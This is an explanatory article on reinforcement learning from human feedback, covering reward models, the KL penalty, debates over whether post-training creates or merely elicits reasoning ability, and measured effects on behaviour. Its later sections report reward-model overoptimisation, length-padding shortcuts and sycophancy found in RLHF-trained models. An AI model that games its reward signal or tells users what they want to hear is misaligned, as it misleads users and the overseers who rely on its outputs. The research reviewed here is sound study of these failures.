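# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its disputed role in model reasoning

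## How training on human feedback works, and what is disputed about it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers that the model has written, and a second model learns from their choices to score any answer. Further training then pushes the first model towards answers that score well. OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, which only continued a piece of text, into a system that follows instructions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all been trained with some version of it.

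Hardly anyone disputes that RLHF changes how a model behaves, but people disagree about whether it changes what the model is able to do. Developers and researchers have claimed that RLHF shapes a model's manner and conduct, and that its ability to pass an exam or reason through a hard problem comes from elsewhere. Whether they are right depends partly on how the training works and partly on which of several different claims they mean.

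### The training pipeline

Training starts with pretraining, in which a developer repeatedly adjusts a neural network so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal from the text but doesn't consistently answer questions. After a question, it may write an answer or more questions, because either can follow a question on the web. Everything the developer does to the model after pretraining is called post-training.

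Most explanations of post-training still follow the recipe that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate chosen example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, picked with a screening test, to write the examples, and the team trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with answers. SFT differs from pretraining only in the text used, since both train the model to predict the next token.

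Next, the model writes several answers to one prompt and a contractor ranks them. OpenAI showed contractors between four and nine answers at a time, which is efficient because ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons. This dataset covered 33,000 prompts. Ranking is also easier than writing, since many people can tell which of two explanations is clearer without being able to write either. But any two of the contractors who produced the training data picked the same answer only about 73% of the time.

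The comparisons serve to fit a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a fine-tuned language model by removing the layer that outputs tokens. To connect scores with choices they used a formula that goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

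P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this to chess players' Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

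Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so the InstructGPT team shifted the scale until the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. A score therefore helps predict which answer a certain group of people would pick, not whether an answer is correct in any absolute sense. In a side experiment, reward models correctly predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time.

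The last stage is the reinforcement learning. It needs prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT) but no further human labels. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the tokens in that answer more probable if the score beat expectations and less probable if it fell short. Left alone, this process tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. So developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. The quantity to maximise is

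expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In practice, the algorithm penalizes each sampled answer by β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one. The penalty is 2.3β for an answer that has become ten times as likely, and 13.8β for one that has gone from a chance of one in a million to near certainty. With β at 0.1, a value picked here for illustration, the second penalty is 1.4 points of reward. Because the penalty is logarithmic, a high enough score can outweigh it even for a rare answer. It is harder to overcome the fact that the model has to write the answer at least once during training before it can be rewarded for it.

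*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the model from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps answers similar to the human-ranked ones the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are meaningful. The InstructGPT team also mixed some ordinary pretraining text into this stage, because without it the models got worse at some standard language tests.

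### Where it came from

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, not language models, to pursue goals that nobody knew how to write as a formula. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A typical judgment took three to five seconds. A reward model fitted to those judgments then scored the agent's behavior, so people had to review less than 1% of it. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

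That backflip has some bearing on the dispute because the robot had no pretrained model in which the ability could already be latent. Learning from human comparisons can therefore produce a new ability. If RLHF does not do so in language models, the reason must lie in the setup, in which a model already trained on an enormous amount of text gets a short period of further training, with a penalty for diverging from the original model.

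Stiennon and colleagues applied that method to a single language task, summarising Reddit posts, using about 65,000 human comparisons and models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Two years later, InstructGPT extended it to the varied requests that OpenAI's customers typed, and the contractors much preferred the results to GPT-3's.

### Methods that get mistaken for it

People often use "RLHF" to mean post-training in general. But post-training also includes methods that use human ratings without reinforcement learning, and others that use reinforcement learning without human ratings. A finding about one method may not apply to the others.

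| Method | Where the signal comes from | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers, usually written by people | No |
| RLHF | Human comparisons, through a fitted reward model | Yes |
| Direct preference optimisation | Human comparisons, used directly | No |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Comparisons made by a language model | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on highly rated samples | The model's own best-rated answers | No |
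| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | A check, such as a matching answer or a passed test | Yes |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. *Dr. Zero* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes it as a simpler offline alternative to PPO. "Offline" means that the model learns from a fixed set of pairs and does not write new answers for scoring during training. AI feedback uses the same method as RLHF but replaces the contractors with a language model, which usually works from a written list of principles.

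Fine-tuning on highly rated samples causes the most confusion, because people do rate the answers. The developer then keeps the best answers and trains the model to imitate them, which makes the method a form of SFT. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 this way, but outsiders long took it for an RLHF model. OpenAI had hinted at the difference in a footnote to its InstructGPT announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), where it wrote that the models on its public service used a "similar but slightly different training method".

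Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) matters most for the argument about reasoning. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert uses two prompts to contrast RLVR with RLHF. If the prompt asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, the answer may be clear or muddled, and only a learned model of human preferences can score it. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final answer and award 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the model's code is run against a set of tests. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first prominent models trained this way on a large scale.

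Released models often combine these methods. Lambert points out that reasoning models still go through large amounts of RLHF, so calling one "trained with RLVR" leaves out part of its training. Other models learn to reason through distillation, which means training on the outputs of a model that has already had RLVR. Distillation is technically SFT, but it can teach a model solutions it would never have found on its own.

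### Three claims that sound like one

The statement that RLHF is not what makes models reason can mean any of the following.

- (A) RLHF did not produce the capability in question.
- (B) Another kind of reinforcement learning, usually RLVR, did produce it.
- (C) No post-training produces capabilities at all; it only draws out what pretraining left in the model.

People who hold A often cite B and C to support it, sometimes together, but the two conflict for any one capability. If RLVR gave a model the ability to solve a class of problems, then post-training sometimes creates capabilities. People miss the conflict because "produce" can mean either making a model able to do something or making it do that thing reliably.

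The first of those is capability creation, and the second is elicitation. Li and Liu (2026) try to make this distinction usable in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. A language model gives some probability, however small, to nearly every string of tokens, so asking whether the base model could possibly have written a given answer does not separate the two. They instead ask what the model can produce within a practical budget of sampling and search, which they call its accessible support. Elicitation shifts probability within the accessible support, while capability creation enlarges it.

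The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts. Given 128 tries, it succeeds at least once about 72% of the time. Training that raises the single-try rate from 1% to 90% will look like a large gain on any benchmark, but by Li and Liu's definition it is only tail reweighting, which they warn is easily misread as new capability. Their account also implies that the fair comparison for reinforcement learning is SFT on samples that a reward model or a checker has already filtered, because beating ordinary SFT does not show that reinforcement learning creates new capability.

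Their definition has a weakness, which they acknowledge. Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many samples are drawn from the base model. An ability that looks new at 128 samples might turn up in the base model at 100,000, so two researchers who choose different sample counts can disagree about whether training created an ability without either having made a mistake.

OpenAI offered an early version of the elicitation view in the 2022 announcement. The company wrote that one way to think of the process was that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since InstructGPT's training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so had limited room to teach anything new. This is a reasonable argument for A as applied to that model, but it is weak support for C. Using little training does not firmly limit what the training can do, and developers have since spent far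 more on reinforcement learning than OpenAI did then.

### A case where A holds and C fails

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tests these claims separately in a small experiment. The researchers pretrained a model of 100 million parameters from scratch, using only ten billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. Because they generated every problem themselves, they knew exactly what the model had seen. They then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate step and the final answer were right.

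On problems of the length the model had met in pretraining, reinforcement learning elicited ability the model already had, raising the single-try score without changing pass@128. But when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than the model could manage, pass@128 rose by as much as 42%. It rose even on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in that round of training and which the base model almost never solved in 128 tries. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce this gain.

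No human ranked any answers in this procedure, so RLHF did not produce the ability to solve the longer problems, and A is true. Post-training did expand which problems the model could solve, so C is false, at least at 128 samples. B is also true, but it doesn't follow from the absence of RLHF alone.

The model is tiny by current standards and handles only sums, so the experiment shows what is possible but doesn't establish what happened in any commercial system. A defender of C can also reply that every operation in the longer problems came from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning only taught the model to string more of them together. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether a longer chain of familiar steps counts as a new capability.

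*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same question with puzzles in a programming language the team invented, so that no pretraining text could have contained the solutions. The starting model solved none of one family of puzzles in 128 tries. Plain reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward. The team then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and switched to all-or-nothing scoring once the model had made some progress. The model went about 450 training steps with almost no success before it jumped to solving nearly all the puzzles. This is strong evidence against C. The evidence on A is less clear than in the arithmetic experiment, because the starting model had already been through post-training by its developer.

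Long tasks make the distinction harder to draw. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to act over many turns, for example by writing code, seeing the test results and trying again. The trained models beat the ones they started from at every number of samples the team tried, which earlier work on single-answer problems had not found. Yet their individual moves were no better. In the coding task, when both models faced the same situation, the trained model made the better next move only 47% of the time. Its advantage came from recovering from errors. After the team deliberately planted one, it made the better move 67% of the time. The starting model might plausibly have made each of the trained model's moves, but it would hardly ever have produced the complete sequence. If each of twenty moves has an even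 chance, all twenty will occur in a row about once in a million attempts. Li and Liu call this kind of change barrier-crossing and place it at the border of their distinction.

### What "not the mechanism" commits a person to

The claim that RLHF is not the mechanism behind an ability is a counterfactual about a model that may never have existed, one with the same pretraining and other training stages but no RLHF. The claim is true if that model would also have the ability.

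The cleanest test is to train one model with RLHF and one without, then compare them, but hardly anyone can afford to do this at the scale of a commercial system. The common substitute is to measure one model just before and just after RLHF, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's exam scores. This shows the immediate effect of RLHF on that model, but not whether a later stage, such as RLVR, would have gone as well without it.

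A fair comparison also requires a good prompt for the earlier model. A base model may fail a question because it writes more questions instead of answering. Ouyang and colleagues tried to prevent this with GPT-3. Two of them spent an hour each looking for the opening text that best got it to follow instructions, and the text they chose closed part of the gap with InstructGPT. Without that kind of effort, researchers will attribute abilities to RLHF that a better prompt would have brought out.

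An ability can depend on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the shares of it lost by removing each can add up to more than 100%. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of problems in an unfamiliar setting. With none or 0.1%, later reinforcement learning could not extend the model's skills to that setting. With 1%, it could, up to the longest problems they tried, but without reinforcement learning most of that ability was missing. Nearly everything a language model does depends on pretraining, so finding that a particular ability does too doesn't settle whether it also depends on RLHF. Settling that requires a comparison with RLHF left out.

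## What the training objective allows in theory

RLHF maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A few lines of algebra show that the best possible solution to this objective is a reweighted version of the starting model. Reweighting is a much weaker restriction than it sounds, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems for the view that post-training only elicits what the model learned in pretraining.

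### The best possible outcome

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the starting model writes answer y, q(y) the probability that the trained model writes it, and R(y) the reward. The aim is to choose q so as to maximise

Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

where the sums run over all possible answers and the probabilities q(y) must add up to 1. Li and Liu solve this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for handling such a constraint. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

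R(y) − β log(q(y) / p(y)) − β + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results.

Suppose one answer gets a reward of 1 and all the others get 0. If the starting model gives the good answer 2% of the time and β is 0.25, the multiplier is exp(4), or about 55. The good answer's weight rises from 0.02 to 1.09, while the combined weight of the others stays at 0.98. After rescaling, the good answer has a probability of 1.09 / 2.07, or about 53%.

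Now suppose the good answer starts at one in a billion and β is 0.05. The multiplier is exp(20), about 485 million, so the good answer has a weight of 0.485 against almost 1 for everything else combined, and its probability at the optimum is about 33%. With β at 0.04 it would be nearly 99%. Li and Liu note that such a change in behaviour can look sudden. A rare answer overtakes a common one as soon as its reward advantage exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio between their starting probabilities, and in this example lowering β from 0.05 to 0.04 is enough.

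Multiplication can't raise a probability of exactly zero, but the function that turns a language model's internal scores into probabilities never outputs an exact zero, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. The formula itself therefore excludes no answer. Setting the reward to β log(q/p) reweights the starting model's answer probabilities, p, into any chosen probabilities, q, including those of a model that solves every problem ever set. The claim that reinforcement learning only reweights the base model may be true at the optimum, but it doesn't establish a limit on what training can achieve.

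### What sampling can find

The formula describes the model that training would produce if it used the reward of every possible answer, but real training uses only the rewards of answers the model writes. If an answer has probability s, the chance that the model writes it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

The answer that starts at 2% turns up about once in 50 attempts, so training soon has something to reinforce. The answer that starts at one in a billion takes a billion attempts on average, and after a million there is still a 99.9% chance that it has never appeared. Until it does, its reward has no effect on training, and the 33% is only theoretical. The search for good answers limits the model here, and changing β doesn't help with that.

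This leads to a better argument that reinforcement learning cannot exceed the base model. It goes roughly as follows.

1. The model trains only on answers that it has written itself.
2. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.
3. If the base model practically never solves a problem, its samples will go on being wrong.
4. So training never teaches the model to solve that problem.

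Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, explain mathematically why a model learns nothing when none of its samples are correct. For rewards of either 1 or 0, they show that several popular algorithms each maximize an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. For REINFORCE, the oldest of them, the function is that probability itself. For rejection sampling, which keeps the correct answers and trains the model to imitate them, it is close to the probability's logarithm. For GRPO, an algorithm from DeepSeek that many reasoning models use, it is close to the arcsine of the probability's square root.

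These functions differ in how much weight they put on hard problems. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, GRPO puts about ten times as much weight as REINFORCE, and rejection sampling a hundred times as much. But none of them gives a problem any weight when every sampled answer is wrong. REINFORCE multiplies each answer's contribution by its reward, which is 0. Rejection sampling has no correct answers to imitate, so it skips the step. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which leaves 0 when all the rewards are 0.

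Davis and Recht conclude in their introduction that fine-tuning cannot make progress "if neither the base model nor the engineer can generate correct answers". This is not one of their theorems, and it does not rule out progress when the engineer can generate correct answers. Their analysis also assumes right-or-wrong rewards. In RLHF, the reward model gives almost every answer a different score, so there is nearly always a training signal. Whether that signal leads towards correct answers depends on the reward model.

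### Ways past the base model

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a problem the base model can't solve will stay unsolved until a correct answer to it appears. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning from one problem changes its answers to others. The reweighting formula leaves this out because it treats each prompt separately.

Shared weights make this kind of progress possible but don't guarantee it. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simplified language model in which all prompts share one set of weights and training adjusts only the final layer. If the starting model has a reasonable chance α of answering a prompt correctly, the number of answers that training has to check grows in proportion to 1/α, but if the model does little better than guessing, that number can grow exponentially with answer length.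 With ten options at each of nine steps, for example, a guess has one chance in a billion of being right.

If a checker can confirm each step as the model takes it, guessing needs only about ten tries per step, or 90 in all. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that rewarding individual steps removes the exponential growth, and they found the same pattern in a small experiment. On prompts where the starting model had almost no chance of success, training with rewards for final answers left the probability of success at zero, while rewards for steps raised it.

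The negative result is about the worst case, and it assumes that each prompt has a single right answer and that the final layer can separate right tokens from wrong ones by a clear margin. Real networks also adjust their earlier layers and may generalise far better. Still, given this result, anyone who thinks a model learned to solve hard problems by practising on other problems needs evidence that it did, beyond the fact that networks generalise.

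The most obvious way for this to happen is through practice on easier problems. Suppose a solution takes nine steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it completes the solution once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 50%, the model will complete the solution once in 512 attempts, which is often enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to work. In both the arithmetic experiment by Zhang and colleagues and the programming puzzles of Sun and colleagues, models got past the base model's limits by starting with something they could already partly do.

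The example also depends on training in many rounds, because progress at each point depends on what the current model can find, not on what the base model could. Some developers also loosen the KL penalty during training. NVIDIA's ProRL, a recipe for long training runs that Wu and colleagues studied, periodically replaces the reference model for the penalty with a more recent one. In theory, two full rounds with such a reset have the same optimum as a single round with β halved, because each round multiplies an answer's relative probability by exp(reward/β). For the one-in-a-billion answer, that would raise the probability from 33% to nearly 100%.

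But a reset can't produce a first correct sample, and long training can also make a model miss questions it could solve before. One ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had missed in thousands of attempts, but it missed 175 that the starting model had solved.

Correct samples can also come from outside the model. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's analysis, the base model only supplies answers to check, so a better source of answers could replace it. An engineer can write solutions, a search program can try many continuations of a half-finished proof, and a code interpreter can return results that the model couldn't work out itself.

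The argument therefore holds for a single problem with an all-or-nothing reward, no related problems and no outside help. Developers rarely train models that way, so the argument is far too weak to support C, the claim that post-training never creates capabilities.

### Four regimes

Li and Liu use the reweighting formula to sort these cases into four regimes. They borrow the idea of free energy from physics, where temperature sets the balance a system reaches between low energy and high entropy. In their version, a high reward corresponds to low energy and β to temperature. For SFT, they treat an answer as low in energy if it is more common among the examples than in the base model's output. They infer this energy from the examples, so it describes the result of SFT but doesn't predict it. It still supports their main point that calling a method "supervised" or "reinforcement" doesn't settle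 whether it creates capabilities.

| Regime | What the base model does | What improvement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling | Examples or preferences that make it consistent |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but within a practical number of samples | A reward or filter that picks out the successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Rarely gets through the intermediate steps | Search, rewards for steps, tools or interaction |
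| Unsupported | Never produces it | New information or a different model |

Raising the probability of an answer that starts at 2% is tail reweighting. Learning the nine-step solution is barrier-crossing if practice on shorter problems or rewards for individual steps can make it reachable. Without such help, the solution is unsupported in practice, although its probability isn't zero.

Li and Liu expect the objection that reinforcement learning does create capabilities. They agree that it can contribute, but they attribute the new capabilities to whatever made new answers reachable, such as search or interaction, and not to reinforcement learning by itself. This distinction matters for identifying which ingredient of a training run produced a capability. It matters less for B, which attributes a capability to another kind of reinforcement learning, because in practice RLVR also includes the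 choice of problems and often partial credit. Barrier-crossing counts against C whichever ingredient is responsible.

### The further limit on RLHF

In RLHF, the reward is a model's estimate of what people would prefer. That estimate can be wrong, and the multiplier exp(reward/β) applies to its errors too. If the reward model overrates a bad answer by 1 point and β is 0.25, the optimal policy raises that answer's probability about 55-fold relative to correctly scored answers of the same quality.

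Such mistakes also become more common as training goes on. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the reward model has to extrapolate more as the language model's answers drift away from those in the reward model's training data.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage this does. Having people judge answers throughout many training runs would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

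The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The formula puts the peak gold score at d = exp(a/b − 1). At 2.7 times that distance, the gold score is back where it started. The formula isn't reliable very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

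Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training of the language model. The model generates n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The gold score again rose and then fell, following d × (a − bd). They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment with n up to 60,000 and found that it still held. This makes the formula more credible than one fitted only to existing results.

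Larger proxies lowered b, which delayed the decline. Extra comparisons had roughly the same effect, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than a smaller one and gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty stopped the model earlier on the same curve without raising the peak, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

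They attribute the decline mainly to the reward model's failure on unfamiliar answers. Random noise in its scores could make the gains smaller than expected, but under their assumptions it couldn't turn them into losses. A reward model that has learned a shortcut can cause losses. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the model may keep rewarding length even when more of it no longer helps.

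Collecting new comparisons during training should help. The team estimates that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds b × d × log k to the final score, so going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. They didn't test this, and the estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits DPO-style methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

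The experiments treat the gold model as always right, so they leave out errors by human raters. Raters sometimes prefer an answer that only looks correct, which adds a further gap between reward and quality in real RLHF. The gold score also does not measure correctness. The experiments show that training a model too far towards a learned preference makes its answers worse, but they do not test whether its reasoning improves before that decline.

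### "Just barely" reinforcement learning

The best-known version of this argument is less technical. In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, opened a post with the claim that *RLHF is just barely RL*. He compared it with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which got its reward from winning games and beat the best human players. If AlphaGo were trained with RLHF, he wrote, people would compare pairs of board positions and pick the one they liked better. A reward model would learn to imitate their taste from perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, and the program would learn to reach positions that people like.

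He thought this would fail because people's taste in positions isn't the same as winning, and because the program would soon find bad positions that the reward model scored highly. He saw the same faults in language models. The reward model is "just a vibe check", he wrote in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, and a model trained against it for too long may start answering prompts with nonsense such as a string of "the"s, so developers have to stop after hundreds or thousands of steps. This is the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had measured two years earlier.

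Karpathy's claim is hard to defend as a statement about algorithms, but it holds up better as one about the reward. One contributor to *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment?*, a LessWrong discussion, sees no principled distinction between RLHF and other standard reinforcement learning. Davis and Recht use one general procedure for both, in which either crowd workers or a verification program can label the answers. Pan and colleagues find that RLHF and RLVR differ mainly in what the reward means.

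The Go example may not apply to every task. People can't reliably recognise a Go move that is better than any they would play, but they can recognise a good backflip, as in the robot experiment by Christiano and colleagues. Karpathy himself thought RLHF was useful because people find it easier to pick a good answer than to write one. By the same logic, it could improve reasoning wherever raters can tell a sound solution from an unsound one. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect less from RLHF than from a reliable check, but it doesn't prove that RLHF did not produce a given ability.

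In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert objects to the related claim that RLHF is "just style transfer". He argues that work on style improves capability as well as the user's experience.

Karpathy also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model at scale in an open domain. OpenAI released o1 about a month later, but checkable problems are closer to Go than to the open-ended tasks he meant, such as summarising an article or telling a joke. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* reports that he later came to doubt reinforcement learning for language models more generally. Lambert also applies the warning about over-optimisation to any scoring function, including those not learned from people. A program that passes every test may still be wrong on inputs the tests don't cover.

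## Experiments on how RLHF changes behaviour

Researchers can isolate the effect of RLHF on behaviour by comparing a model after RLHF with the same model after SFT alone. A comparison with the base model also includes the effects of SFT, and a comparison between finished chatbots includes those of every other stage of their training. Researchers have made all three comparisons, and the results are much firmer for some behaviours than for others.

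### InstructGPT

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to compare answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with text chosen to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

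SFT accounts for part of that improvement. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against the largest model trained with SFT alone. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a lead of 1.0 points, and the 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of 1.7. By that rough measure, RLHF supplied a little over half of the improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT.

A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as the people whose choices had trained the reward model. The results also hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, most of which weren't phrased as instructions. But both groups came from the same hiring companies and the data was over 96% English, so the preference may not extend to everyone who uses such a model.

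Accuracy improved too, though less evenly. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Contractors had preferred this small model to the full-sized GPT-3, so their preference is a poor guide to truthfulness. Because these comparisons are with GPT-3, some of the improvement may come from SFT.

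InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although such prompts were very rare in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could do the same tasks with more careful prompting, so in the wider dispute this counts as elicitation of abilities the model already had.

RLHF also lowered the models' scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage; and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage reversed much of these losses without making contractors like the answers less.

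The losses don't seem to be inevitable with RLHF. Anthropic's 2022 paper, *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, reports that the training improved results on almost all of its language tests. Anthropic's procedure differed in several ways, such as refreshing the reward model and the language model about once a week with new human comparisons. The two results therefore don't show which difference mattered.

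### Generalisation and variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with SFT in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They took the same base models through each stage of training, for summarisation and for following instructions, and tested them on inputs both like and unlike the training data. For instance, they also tested models trained to summarise Reddit posts on news articles. RLHF generalised better than SFT, especially when the test inputs were very different from the training data.

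However, RLHF also made the models' answers less varied. Given the same prompt several times, the RLHF models produced answers that were much more alike than those of the SFT models. On some measures, even their answers to different prompts were more alike. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes other work in which models also performed well on new prompts but concentrated probability on a few likely answers.

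The reweighting formula shows why this happens. Suppose a model has ten equally likely ways of answering a prompt, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 points above the rest. With β at 0.05, the formula multiplies that answer's weight by exp(4), or about 55, which raises its probability from 10% to 86%. So a reward difference too small for most readers to notice can remove most of the variety. If all ten answers had the same reward, their relative probabilities would not change. The probabilities can become more even only if the reward favours answers that the starting model gave less often.

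GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues make a general version of this argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026). They show that with common settings, such as a weak penalty, even a model that solved the objective perfectly would suffer mode collapse, meaning it would produce only one or a few kinds of output. Better optimisation therefore would not fix the problem. Mode collapse also has causes other than reinforcement learning. The model text-davinci-002 had never been through RLHF, though people often cited it as an example of RLHF causing mode collapse.

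Whether the loss of variety matters depends on what counts as variety. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only answers that are good enough to use. By this measure, models trained on preferences produced more varied content than SFT or base models, mainly because more of their answers met the standard. For example, if a base model writes twenty very different short programs but only two of them run, the user has only two to choose from. The wording and sentence structure of the preference-trained models were still more uniform.

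RLHF's narrowing of a model's outputs also affects measurements of reasoning. Extra attempts don't help a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a problem, but a more varied model may eventually find the right one. RLHF could therefore lower pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) when k is large, without removing any knowledge from the model. The same change could raise the model's score on a single attempt.

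### Length

A reward model can learn to give credit for length itself. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) uses three preference datasets to examine how much of the benefit of RLHF comes from this shortcut. In these settings, most of the increase in reward came from longer answers.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length. Training with this reward reproduced most of the improvement over SFT that ordinary RLHF had achieved in their evaluations. They also tried various ways to discourage long answers, and concluded that the reward models were the main source of the problem because they easily learned a bias towards length from the preference data.

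This result weakens the evidence from preference tests in general. If judges like long answers and the reward model has learned to reward them, a high win rate can come partly from padding. The result doesn't show that 73%, or any other particular share, of InstructGPT's wins over SFT came from padding. The experiment covers only a few datasets and open models from 2023, and developers have since had good reason to correct for length. But a preference test that doesn't control for length can't show how much the content improved.

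### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published the first large study of it, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They found that RLHF made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and that larger models did this more.

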